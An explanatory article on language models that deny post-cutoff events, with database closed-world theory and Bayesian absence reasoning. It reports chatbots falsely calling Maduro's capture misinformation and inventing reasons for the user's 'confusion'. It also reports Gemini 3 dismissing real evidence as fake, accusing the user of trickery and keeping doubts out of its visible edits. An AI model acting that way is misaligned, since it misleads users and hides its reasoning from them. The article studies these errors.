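# Closed-world reasoning errors in language models facing events after their training cutoff

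## Training cutoffs and the mistake of calling the unknown false

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing that ends at some date, the training cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years afterward and eventually ask about a post-cutoff event, such as an election, a product launch or an arrest. Usually the only justified answer is "I do not know". The model sometimes gives that answer, but at other times it replies that the event did not happen, that the evidence for it is fake, or that the question must be a test. This is called a closed-world reasoning error, after the closed-world assumption, a rule in database theory that treats whatever a record leaves out as false.

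### Where the cutoff comes from

Developers make a chatbot in two broad stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts web pages, books and computer code well. The model acquires most of its knowledge of the world at this stage, and none of that knowledge is newer than the newest document in the training data. Post-training, which is shorter, uses example conversations and graded answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant with consistent ways of responding, including to questions it cannot answer.

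Those habits differ a great deal between models. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs from questions about dated events, compared two Google models on questions about events after their estimated cutoffs. The small Gemma 3-4B declined to answer 13% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%, a difference the paper attributes to post-training. A model's answer to "what year is it?" also comes mostly from post-training, at least in the small open models that van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues examined in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

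A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so its release date is a hard upper limit on what they can contain, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. A developer's stated cutoff is a less strict limit. It marks when answers start to become unreliable, and the real cutoff can be a few months later. A chatbot's own report of its cutoff is even less reliable. In daily polling, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) recorded Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, giving its cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026 on several days, and the model's other answers changed on exactly those days.

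A frozen model can still receive newer information through the text it is given. The operator of a service can supply some in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message that often includes today's date. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and the surrounding software fetches web results and adds them to the conversation as text. Search is optional, and the same model can behave quite differently with and without its tools. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, users reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but put the date at May 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. One of them explained that the app has tools for looking up the date.

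### The capture of Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. They reached his compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern time and were back over water by 3:29, according to Fortune (2026). An Associated Press story by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) was online by 8:35 that morning.

Some hours after the raid, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reproduces the worst replies. ChatGPT began with "That didn't happen", denied both the invasion and the capture, and then offered explanations for the user's "confusion". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes these explanations in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*: sensational headlines, social media misinformation,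 and confusing sanctions or charges with military action. The search service Perplexity said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", gave Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and suggested that any sensational claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff in September 2024, sixteen months before the raid, and WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for such systems. CJR disagreed, on good evidence. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the system searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the weights were probably still as out of date, and the difference was whether a search ran. Chatbot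 companies do not search on every question, because searching costs money and takes time, and they do not disclose how their software decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computation to the reply. Marcus, who found ChatGPT's answer already corrected a couple of hours after WIRED's test, guessed instead that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

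Neither explanation accounts for the wording. A missed search explains why the reply contained no news from January 2026, but not why the reply was "that didn't happen" rather than "my information ends in September 2024 and I have nothing on this", which was true and no harder to produce. CJR is a little generous when it calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate for having mentioned late 2025, because that date qualifies the sentence about who was president and not the flat statement that there had been no invasion.

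The problem continued after the first hours of a breaking story. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on a personal blog, recounts a later conversation in which ChatGPT eventually accepted Sanae Takaichi's rise to power in Japan but still would not accept Maduro's fall. This is one user's anecdote, but it suggests that a day or two of news coverage may not fix the problem.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

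Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, had early access and tried it the day before. His account, which the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes at length, is the best-known example of a model rejecting evidence about the present. When Karpathy told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, it produced a series of reasons why he must be tricking it. It labelled the 2025 articles and images he supplied as AI-generated fakes. It did the same with real Wikipedia entries, listing the "dead giveaways", and with small details in the thumbnails of Google Image results.

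Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model looked up the date and reversed itself completely. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes its reply, which included the line "My internal clock was wrong" and an apology for "gaslighting". The reply also attributed the mistake to training data that ended in 2024. That may well be right, but a model's explanation of its own output is also generated text and deserves no special trust as a diagnosis.

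Karpathy suspected another cause, a stale system prompt left over from an earlier version. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some reason to doubt the user, and its mistake would be easier to excuse. But a stale prompt cannot explain every case. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in the same review that Gemini 3's system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, and that in its working notes the model treated this date as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction. The edits it returned gave no hint of this. Another user quoted there described Gemini doubting the date even after web searches, so Karpathy's session could also have ended with the model unconvinced.

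### Four responses to an unfamiliar true event

Models make different kinds of claims when asked about events after their training cutoff, though journalists tend to call all of these replies "hallucination" or "outdated information". A question about a video game shows the differences more clearly than one about politics. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides in Minecraft. The item is real and provides four points, but the game's wiki did not document it until July 2025, and the researchers gave their models access to nothing newer than March 2025.

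Google's Gemma 4 31B, given the older wiki pages, replied that they did not contain the answer and listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. This is abstention, in which a model gives no verdict because it lacks the information. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, also given older pages, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give zero points. This is denial, the assertion that something real does not exist or did not happen, or that reports of it are fabricated. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, given no pages, answered eight points, which is an invented detail.

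Stale answers arise from a different kind of question, one about a fact that has changed since the cutoff. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a search-equipped model that named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in August 2026, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

Only denial is strictly a closed-world error, because only denial treats a missing record as proof that a claim is false. Invention is the opposite error, as when Llama's reply assumes that the armor exists. A stale answer relies on a record the model does have, but it is similar to a closed-world error because it assumes, without saying so, that nothing has changed since. It becomes a denial if a user says that Lores now runs PayPal and the model replies that this is wrong.

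People confuse the four partly because a single reply can contain several of them. Perplexity's answer about Maduro combined a denial with a stale fact, and ChatGPT's supported a denial with invented reasons for the user's supposed mistake. Qwen's reply about the horse armor then gave the figure for golden armor, in case the user had meant that.

Abstention and denial are the hardest labels to tell apart. *SEAT* (2025), which concerns ways of adding knowledge to a model without damaging its ability to abstain, includes an example in which a model was asked whom the US envoy Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on 11 April 2025 (Vladimir Putin). The model replied that it was not aware of any such meeting, which is a reasonable abstention, but added that the user "may have incorrect or incomplete information", which starts to lean towards denial. When Thakur and colleagues had people check an automatic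 judge's labels for model replies, the people and the judge agreed on 96% of them, and the disagreements were mostly over replies that began with an abstention and continued with a denial. Some of the study's findings, including the one about whether newer models do better, changed under a lenient rule that counts denials as abstentions.

### The premise that fails

In its simplest form the reasoning behind a denial has three lines:

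> I have no record of this event.
> My record is complete.
> So the event did not happen.

The argument is valid, and in the Maduro case the premise "I have no record of this event" was true. The false premise was "my record is complete", because a record that stops in September 2024 cannot be complete for January 2026.

The assumption that an unrecorded event did not happen can hold, or nearly hold, for dates well before the training cutoff. Suppose someone had asked the same version of ChatGPT whether US forces captured Maduro in January 2020. Newspapers, books and encyclopedias would have covered such an event for more than four years before the cutoff, so the lack of any record would be an excellent reason to answer "no". Answering "I cannot know" would be under-closure, the mistake of treating a question as open when the record is good enough to settle it. Over-closure is the mistake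 of answering "no" when the record justifies only "unknown". The right answer depends on coverage, the probability that the model would have a record of the event if it had happened. Coverage of a president's capture is close to one if the date in question is January 2020 and close to zero if it is sixteen months after the cutoff.

Over-closure is a fault in the grounds for an answer, so an over-closed answer can still be correct. Thakur and colleagues score answers on this basis. A model that declares an unfamiliar item nonexistent gets no credit for recognizing a gap in its knowledge, even if the claim is correct, because the model had no means of checking it.

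The Gemini episode suggests that the false premise may come from a wrong date, which makes it look reasonable to assume that the model's record is complete. If it were still 2024, a record ending in 2024 would be nearly complete, and an article dated November 2025 would have to be fake or fictional. This is why it matters so much here whether a model has temporal situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own cutoff, today's date and the gap between them. The three lines are still a reconstruction. They set out what would have to be true for the denial to be justified, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT or Gemini computes anything like them internally.

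Post-training may also make models more likely to call true claims about recent events false. Developers want models to notice when a question rests on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models decline to answer, treats false premises and events after pretraining as separate situations, and counts abstaining as correct in both. But neither a false premise nor a true premise about an event after the cutoff appears in the training text. A model that has learned to correct users' false premises will therefore also "correct" true ones unless it has some way to tell them apart.

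### What a denial does to the person asking

Someone who has just read the Associated Press story can dismiss ChatGPT's answer, but someone trying to check a rumor may be misled by it. CJR worries that confident denials persuade such users that somebody has manipulated them, at a time when more people are asking chatbots about the news. An abstention would send these users to look elsewhere, whereas a denial that labels the story "misinformation" discourages them from looking and casts suspicion on the outlets that reported it correctly. Software is less able than people to catch the mistake. Thakur and colleagues note that a human may know that a new law has just passed, whereas an AI agent that takes another model's answer as input may not notice that the denial is unsupported. Training models to believe any claim with a recent date would only replace this error with credulity. *Can you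 make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) observes that a model "has no prior to overcome" when a false claim is dated after its cutoff.

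## The closed-world assumption in databases and logic

Some records can safely be assumed complete. An airline's table lists every flight it operates, because the airline cannot sell seats on a flight missing from the table. If the table has no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the airline has no such flight, and a clerk who checks the table is right to answer "no". In the late 1970s, database researchers began to work out what this inference assumes. They later found ways to limit it to the parts of a record that are complete. One of these, a completeness statement with a date attached, fits a training cutoff closely.

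### Reiter's rule

The flight table comes from Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report published as a book chapter in 1978. A smaller example in the same report shows why a special rule is necessary. A school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. Its table lists four pairs, in which a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Anyone who reads the table will conclude that c and d do not teach B. Ordinary logic does not support this conclusion, because the four rows imply nothing about pairs missing from the table. To make it follow, the school would have to record the eight other pairs and mark each one as false. An airline that flies 300 routes among 100 airports would have to list 9,600 routes that it does not fly.

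Reiter's solution is to store only the positive facts and treat every other simple statement as false. Formally, the rule concerns ground atoms, which are statements that assert one relation between named things, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". Write $DB$ for the database and $DB \vdash A$ for "A is provable from the database". The closed-world assumption (CWA) replaces $DB$ with

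$$DB \cup \{\neg A : A \text{ is a ground atom and } DB \nvdash A\}$$

The closed-world assumption adds "not A" for every ground atom A that the database does not entail. The software never has to write these negations out. To find who does not teach B, it looks up the teachers who do and subtracts them from the list of all teachers. Reiter showed that a wide class of closed-world questions can be answered with such look-ups and set operations.

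The closed-world assumption requires a record with no gaps. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not just leave that pair out of the table, because a missing pair means "no". Under the assumption, every ground atom is either true or false, and none can be unknown. Reiter thought most applications met this requirement for complete records, which was reasonable for airline and inventory databases.

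### The open-world reading

The closed-world assumption does not hold for much of the structured data on the web. The Semantic Web is an effort to publish data in a form that programs can combine across sites. Its standard format, RDF, expresses each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. RDF follows the open-world assumption (OWA), as Darari, Razniewski and colleagues note in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, so a triple missing from a source is treated as unknown. This suits a source like Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of over 100 million items that nobody expects to be complete.

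Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare the two assumptions on a toy record for Marie Curie. The record gives her citizenship as Polish and lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. Whether she was an Australian citizen is "no" under the CWA and "unknown" under the OWA. The closed-world answer is better here, but the same rule also yields "no" for her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which she won but the record omits.

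When a record holds only positive facts, the OWA avoids that mistake by never yielding "no". A system that follows it must return an empty list when asked for the Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, because any winner might have a US citizenship that nobody entered. The OWA therefore leads to under-closure wherever the record is complete, while the CWA leads to over-closure wherever it has gaps.

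### A "no" from a failed search

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analysed the procedure that logic programming languages such as Prolog use to conclude that a statement is false. The program tries to prove P, and if every possible proof fails, it concludes "not P".

Suppose a travel database has one rule that two cities are connected if there is a direct flight between them, and another that they are connected if a traveler can get there with one change of plane. To check whether Vancouver and Toulouse are connected, the program looks for a direct flight, then tries every possible stopover, and answers "no" if it finds no route. Clark showed that such answers follow logically from what he called the completed database, in which each relation's separate "if" rules become a single "if and only if" rule. In this example, two cities are connected if and only if there is a direct flight or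 a one-stop route. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, uses ∼a for a negation that depends on this completion and the usual ¬a for one that does not. English has no such pair of signs, so a reply like "that didn't happen" reads the same whether it rests on evidence or on a search that found nothing.

Conclusions drawn under the CWA are non-monotonic, meaning new information can remove them. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already follows from the others. Under the CWA, "there is no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse" follows from today's table but will no longer follow tomorrow if the airline adds the route. The conclusion rested only on the absence of that row, so adding the row removes it without creating a contradiction.

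The chatbots that dismissed news articles as fake said the event "did not happen". If such a denial rests only on a missing record, using it to reject a report that would fill the gap is circular. An airline's software, for example, does not reject a new flight because the flight was missing from its records. The case is different if there is independent evidence against the report, or a well-founded claim that the record is complete for the date in question. If the record is claimed to be complete, the report and that claim cannot both be right, and choosing between them is a problem of belief revision.

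### Where the rule contradicts itself

Reiter's rule can also turn a consistent database into a contradictory one. Suppose a database contains only "A or B". It does not entail A, because B alone might be true, so the rule adds "not A". It does not entail B either, so the rule adds "not B". The database now contains "A or B", "not A" and "not B", which cannot all be true.

Records that stop at a date contain many statements like this. A record that ends in September 2024 supports "either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump will win the US presidential election in November", barring accidents, but does not settle which. The CWA then adds that Harris did not win and Trump did not win.

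Reiter proved that the contradiction cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, one whose entries are plain facts and rules with at most one positive conclusion. Flight tables are Horn databases. For databases that contain "or" statements, Jack Minker proposed a generalized closed-world assumption in 1982. Roughly, it adds "not A" only if A is not one of the alternatives in an unresolved "or" statement. It therefore leaves open whether Harris or Trump was elected, while a person who appears in no such statement still counts as not elected.

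John McCarthy's circumscription, from 1980, keeps only the possible states of the world in which as few of the chosen statements as possible are true. "A or B" then implies that exactly one of the two is true. That is right for an election, but Reiter pointed out that it is wrong for a coin that has landed on a checkerboard, since the coin may be touching both a black square and a white one.

Neither repair handles missing data. If a table has no row for an event after the table's last date, and no "or" statement mentions the event, both repairs still imply that the event did not happen.

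### Completeness statements

Handling gaps in a record requires information about which parts are complete. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, was early to treat this information as part of what a database should store alongside its facts. A completeness statement is a claim that a record contains all the true facts of some described kind. Many such statements already exist in ordinary prose. Darari, Nutt and colleagues (2018), in *Completeness Management for RDF Data Sources*, counted around 24,000 editor-verified statements for casts and crews on the film website IMDb, and their search of Wikipedia for phrases such as "list is complete" returned about 14,000 results.

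Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, use a formal version called a local closed-world assumption (LCWA). It consists of a relation P and a condition Ψ, the "window of expertise". For a table D, the expression LCWA(P(x), Ψ(x)) means

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\Psi(x) \rightarrow (P(x) \rightarrow P(x) \in D)\bigr)$$

A database table can be declared complete for everything that meets a given condition, which means that if the relation really holds for such a thing, the table has a row for it. For example, the phone list of a computer science department is complete for members of the department but not for outside collaborators. The list gives one number for Bart Delvaux, a member, so Delvaux does not also have the number 3962836, because the list would include it. The list gives two numbers for Leen Desmet, from philosophy,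 but it may be missing others, so whether 3212445 is also Desmet's is unknown. If the department adds a statement that the list has all of Desmet's numbers, it follows that 3212445 is not one of them, even though the list has not changed.

The CWA and the OWA are the two extremes of this scheme. A window that contains everything gives the CWA, and an empty window gives the OWA. A statement then gets one of three labels:

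| What the record contains | CWA | OWA | LCWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement, or a proof of it | true | true | true |
| Its negation, or a proof of that | false | false | false |
| Neither, and the case is inside a window | false | unknown | false |
| Neither, and the case is outside every window | false | unknown | unknown |

The hard part is then deciding whether a case is inside a window. The condition has to hold in the real world, so a person has to know Desmet's department before concluding anything from a missing number. Reasoning about complicated questions can also be very slow. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues prove that finding all the certain answers is intractable in general, and they offer a fast approximation that can miss some.

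Under a simple test in a patent, Levy (1999), *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, an answer is complete if inserting new rows could not change it. Completeness statements limit which insertions are possible. Darari and colleagues illustrate this with an invented space mission, Apollo 99. The record lists two crew members, Tony and Ted, and one child, Toby, who is Tony's. From this alone, there might be another crew member with children, Toby might have a sibling, and Ted might have a child whom nobody entered. If completeness statements establish that the record has the whole crew, all of Tony's children and all of Ted's, no allowed insertion can change the answer, so Toby is the only child of anyone on the crew. A "no" covered by a completeness statement is still non-monotonic in form, but if the statement is true, no row that would overturn the "no" will ever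 be added.

A false completeness statement does more harm than none, so the source of these statements matters. One source is a count. If a biography says Curie advised eight students and the record lists eight, the list is complete. If she won 37 awards and the record lists two, its recall (the share of true facts it contains) is 2/37, or about 5%. Coverage is the same idea applied to a single event and expressed as a probability.

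Razniewski and colleagues also describe rules of thumb that don't require a count. One assumes that if a record lists any awards for a person, it lists them all. Applied to the toy Curie record, this would again wrongly imply that she did not win the chemistry prize. Another treats a list as complete once it has stopped growing. That may work for Wikidata, which people keep editing, but it would be useless for a language model because nothing in its frozen weights grows.

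### An agent that keeps track of what it knows

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, put local closure to work in XII, a planner for a software agent that operates a computer by issuing Unix commands. The agent cannot assume that it knows about every file. But once it has run `ls -a`, which lists everything in a directory, it does know that the directory contains nothing else. Recording this as negative facts would take infinitely many entries, one for each file name that is not there. XII instead keeps a separate store of closure formulas, in which a single entry records that the agent has all the files in `/tex`. It labels a statement in three steps:

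1. If the statement is in the store of facts, return the value recorded there, true or false.
2. If it is absent and the closure store implies that the agent has complete information about it, return false.
3. Otherwise, return unknown.

The purpose was to save effort. Suppose the agent asks Alaska Airlines for a flight from Seattle to San Francisco under $80 and finds none. Unless it knows that the airline's list of its flights is complete, it will contact one travel agency after another about the same flights.

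XII must also detect when closure ends. If the agent knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows them all. It can also lose closure by moving in a new file whose length it doesn't know, which Golden and colleagues call domain growth. Moving a file out preserves closure, since the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files. XII can track these changes because its own actions cause them. The planner assumes that nothing else changes the world without its knowledge, though according to a footnote, the working agent relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiration times. A language model is in a much worse position because its domain grows every day after the cutoff, through events that it did not cause and that leave no trace in its weights.

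### A dated table of heads of government

If a record is no longer updated while the world keeps changing, its completeness statement needs a date. Darari and colleagues modelled their dated statements on a Wikipedia template that marks a list as complete and up to date as of a given day. The statement "The crew lists of Tarantino's movies are complete up to 2012" stays true when Tarantino makes another film, but without the date it could become false. They also define a question's guaranteed completeness date as the latest date up to which its answer is sure to be complete. If the crew lists are complete up to 2012 and the cast lists up to 2017, then a list of people who were both cast and crew is guaranteed to be complete only up to 2012.

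Consider a table that records when people took office as head of government. Its compilers stop collecting on a date T, 31 October 2024. They work from reference books that run up to four months behind events, so the last months before T are thin, and the compilers vouch for the table only up to 30 June 2024. Three of its rows are:

| Country | Head of government | Took office |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fumio Kishida | 4 October 2021 |
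| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer | 5 July 2024 |

The completeness statement is LCWA(TookOffice(p, c, d), d ≤ 30 June 2024). Written out:

> For every person p, country c and date d up to 30 June 2024, if p took office as head of government of c on d, then the table has a row for p, c and d.

Now ask whether Japan got a new prime minister in each of four months for which the table has no Japanese row:

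| Month | CWA | OWA | LCWA | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | no | unknown | no | No change |
| October 2024 | no | unknown | unknown | Shigeru Ishiba took office |
| January 2025 | no | unknown | unknown | No change |
| October 2025 | no | unknown | unknown | Sanae Takaichi took office |

The "no" for March 2023 can be proved from the table and its completeness statement. If somebody had taken office that month, the table would have a row for it, because the completeness statement covers dates before 30 June 2024. There is no such row, so nobody took office. The same argument fails for October 2025 because the completeness statement does not cover that date. The table is consistent with Takaichi taking office that month and also with nobody doing so. January 2025 gets the same label for the same reason, and the CWA's "no" for that month is over-closed even though it happens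 to be correct.

October 2024 is before T, but it falls in the thin months. If the compilers had carelessly dated their statement 31 October 2024, a "no" would have followed logically from it but been false. Rows from the thin months can still support "yes" answers. Starmer's row proves that Britain got a new prime minister in July 2024, however many other rows are missing. A missing row in these months is also some evidence against a change of government, but the labels true, false and unknown cannot express how strong that evidence is.

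"Who is prime minister of Japan?" looks like a question without any "no" in it. To answer it from this table, though, a program needs a rule such as:

> p is in office in country c on day d if p took office there on or before d, and nobody else took office there between then and d.

The condition after "and" is a negation, which the program treats as true when it finds no later row. For 1 June 2024 the rule gives Kishida, and the completeness statement supports that answer. For 1 November 2025 the rule still gives Kishida if the program applies the CWA, but the answer is out of date. Darari and colleagues limit their dated statements to facts that never stop being true, so the table records that someone took office, which remains true, and the rule determines who holds office.

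To answer who is prime minister *now*, the program also needs today's date so it can tell whether d lies outside the window. If it has the wrong date, as Gemini 3 did, even an accurate completeness statement does not help.

### Where a language model differs from a table

A language model's knowledge is spread over its weights, so there is no list of rows to search for a missing fact. The same model may produce a fact in response to one wording of a question and not another, so even "I have no record of this" is less certain for a model than for a database. Razniewski and colleagues assume for simplicity that everything in a record is true, but a model's statements can be false, as when Llama gave copper horse armor eight armor points.

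A model has no stored completeness statement either. XII has a separate closure store, which its program consults every time a fact is missing. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are a cutoff date in the system prompt and whatever the model learned in training about where its own knowledge ends, but the model can answer without checking either of these. A person can put the three-step labelling rule in the prompt, but whether the model follows it has to be tested.

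A single cutoff date is also much less precise than the statement about heads of government, which includes a relation as well as a date. Text from the weeks before a cutoff may cover a change of prime minister in Japan thoroughly but not mention a new item in a video game. An accurate statement for a model would need a separate date range for each kind of fact, and the ranges would have gradual edges because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterward.

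The analogy is also loose because databases mostly store positive facts, whereas ordinary text contains many negative ones, which makes closed-world errors harder to identify. A model that answers that Stephen Hawking did not win a Nobel Prize may be repeating a sentence from its training data rather than inferring it from the absence of a record. ChatGPT's "that didn't happen" about the capture of Maduro must have had another basis, since no text from before September 2024 could have reported that there was no such raid in January 2026. It could have been based on the absence of any record, for example, or on an estimate that such a raid was improbable.

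## When not having heard of something counts against it

When a record is thin, as the table of heads of government is for October 2024, a gap in it is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people reason from such gaps since the 1970s, and their work leads to a short formula for how much a gap should lower belief in an event.

### Inference from lack of knowledge

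In the late 1970s the psychologist Allan Collins gathered about 60 answers to everyday questions from four people and sorted the reasoning behind them into types. *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* describes a common type, the lack-of-knowledge inference, in which a person concludes that something is false because they would know about it if it were true. For example, Collins would have heard that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was very tall if Kissinger were six feet six inches, so he can infer that Kissinger is shorter. This inference assumes only that a person would know the particular fact in question, which is a weaker assumption than that their knowledge is complete.

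Collins lists seven conditions that make the inference more certain. Importance is one, since people are more likely to know Kissinger's height than a lesser-known senator's. Unusualness also helps, because a height of seven feet two is less likely to begin with and would attract more attention if it were real. When a startling claim is about an event long before a model's cutoff, both effects are reasons to answer "no". After the cutoff, only the low likelihood counts against the claim, because any reports of the event would have come too late to be in the training data.

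Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested the idea on 14 undergraduates, who rated how likely it was that a character had had some experience, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated whether she had also seen a robin. The average rating across ten scenarios was 1.26, but it fell to −0.78 when the students learned that the character could not remember the experience. Among characters who could not remember, the average was −1.46 for experts, such as a niece who knew a lot about birds, and −0.10, close to neutral, for novices. Not remembering also lowered ratings more for memorable things, such as a robin, than for less memorable ones, such as a wren.

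The sample was small, and the students were judging other people's memories. The study did not settle how people estimate their own expertise. One hypothesis was that they go by how many similar things they can recall. A character who remembers five kinds of bird should then seem less likely to have forgotten a robin than one who remembers two. The second experiment found the opposite, although Gentner and Collins suspected that its scenarios had not made the students think about expertise. For a language model, the number of related facts would be a poor guide in any case, because a model might produce hundreds of correct facts about Venezuelan politics without any of them showing that its training data extends to January 2026.

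### Five conditions for relying on silence

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), treats the inference as a way of depending on other people. In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg explains that someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can be confident that it is still standing. But someone who has heard nothing about conditions in a local prison can conclude almost nothing about them, because news outlets may not report on them. A friend of Goldberg's wrongly denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply worldwide, reasoning that they would have heard about it. The decline had received little coverage.

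*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) names Goldberg's five conditions. The table applies them to the version of ChatGPT whose training text ended in September 2024, comparing an imagined capture of Maduro in January 2020 with his real capture in January 2026.

| Condition | What it requires | January 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Somebody reports on events of this kind | met | met |
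| Reliable coverage | Those sources would find out and publish | met | met |
| Sufficient interval | The report has had time to arrive | met | not met |
| Silence | No report has arrived | met | met |
| Receptivity | A published report would have reached this reader | met | not met |

Reporters covered the real capture within hours, but the model's weights had been fixed before it happened and so contained none of that coverage. A person who hears nothing for another week has slightly more reason to think that nothing happened. The same week gives a frozen model no further evidence, because its weights would be the same whether or not the event had occurred.

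### The formula

Logic textbooks list "nobody has shown that it is true, so it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reply in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". A drug is probably safe if good trials have found no side effects. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a much weaker argument of the same general kind. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) trace its weakness in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* to a low prior belief in ghosts and to tests that would be poor at detecting them. A test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting something that is really there, and coverage is the same measure for a record.

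Let $p$ be the prior, meaning the probability that the event happened before anyone consults the record, and let $c$ be the coverage. If the event happened, the record lacks it with probability $1-c$. If the event did not happen, the record is certain to lack it, assuming no false memories. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

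If 500 of 1,000 possible events happened, then $p = 0.5$, and a record with coverage of 0.95 contains 475 of those 500 events and lacks 25. It also lacks the 500 events that never happened. Of the 525 events missing from the record, only 25, or about 5%, happened.

| Coverage $c$ | Real but missing | Never happened | P(event given no record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 500 | 0.375 |
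| 0.02 | 490 | 500 | 0.495 |

A coverage of 0.02 is plausible for most events after a cutoff, and at that level a missing record lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.495. At $c = 1$ the probability falls to zero whatever the prior, which is the closed-world assumption. At $c = 0$ it stays at $p$, so the missing record changes nothing. The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly right only when coverage is zero. Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defense secretary, used it against critics of the Iraq war when nobody had found the weapons that were supposed to be there, and Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think this was unwarranted.

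Real records sometimes list events that never happened. Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died. If an event that never happened has probability $f$ of being listed, then $(1-c)$ in the formula becomes $(1-c)/(1-f)$. This changes little as long as $f$ is small. If $f$ equals $c$, the record is as likely to list an event that never happened as one that did, so an event's absence from it is no evidence about whether the event happened.

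More searching helps only if each search could have succeeded. If five independent searches with a coverage of 0.4 each find nothing, an even chance that something exists falls to about 7%. If coverage is zero, fifty failed searches leave that chance unchanged. Asking a model the same question fifty times is not equivalent to fifty independent searches, because every answer comes from the same weights.

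People follow the formula at least roughly. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested this with Cardiff students, who read a reference for James, an applicant to study mathematics. The reference said only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. When it came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for the whole course, the students became less inclined to admit him. The same reference from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. The omission was informative when it came from the teacher, who would have known whether James was good at mathematics and would have mentioned it, whereas the tutor might not have known. The direct comparison between the two referees was only narrowly significant. Predictions calculated from the students' own probability estimates using Bayes' theorem correlated with their ratings at 0.43, which is respectable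 but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Coverage varies with more than the date

The coverage values above are illustrative. For a model, coverage is the product of three probabilities: that somebody wrote about the event, that the text reached the training data, and that the model recalls it when asked. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.55, coverage is only about 0.4, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

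An event's date mainly affects whether text about it is written in time for training. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a large collection of facts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose reported cutoff was 1 June 2024. The collection had 232 entries for deaths in 2024, but they became much rarer later in the year, with fewer than 20 in June and the months after it. Death rates don't fall as a cutoff approaches, so most of that decline must be in coverage. The decline begins at different points for different models, and van Adrichem and colleagues use estimates of that point based on which month's version of a text a model predicts best.

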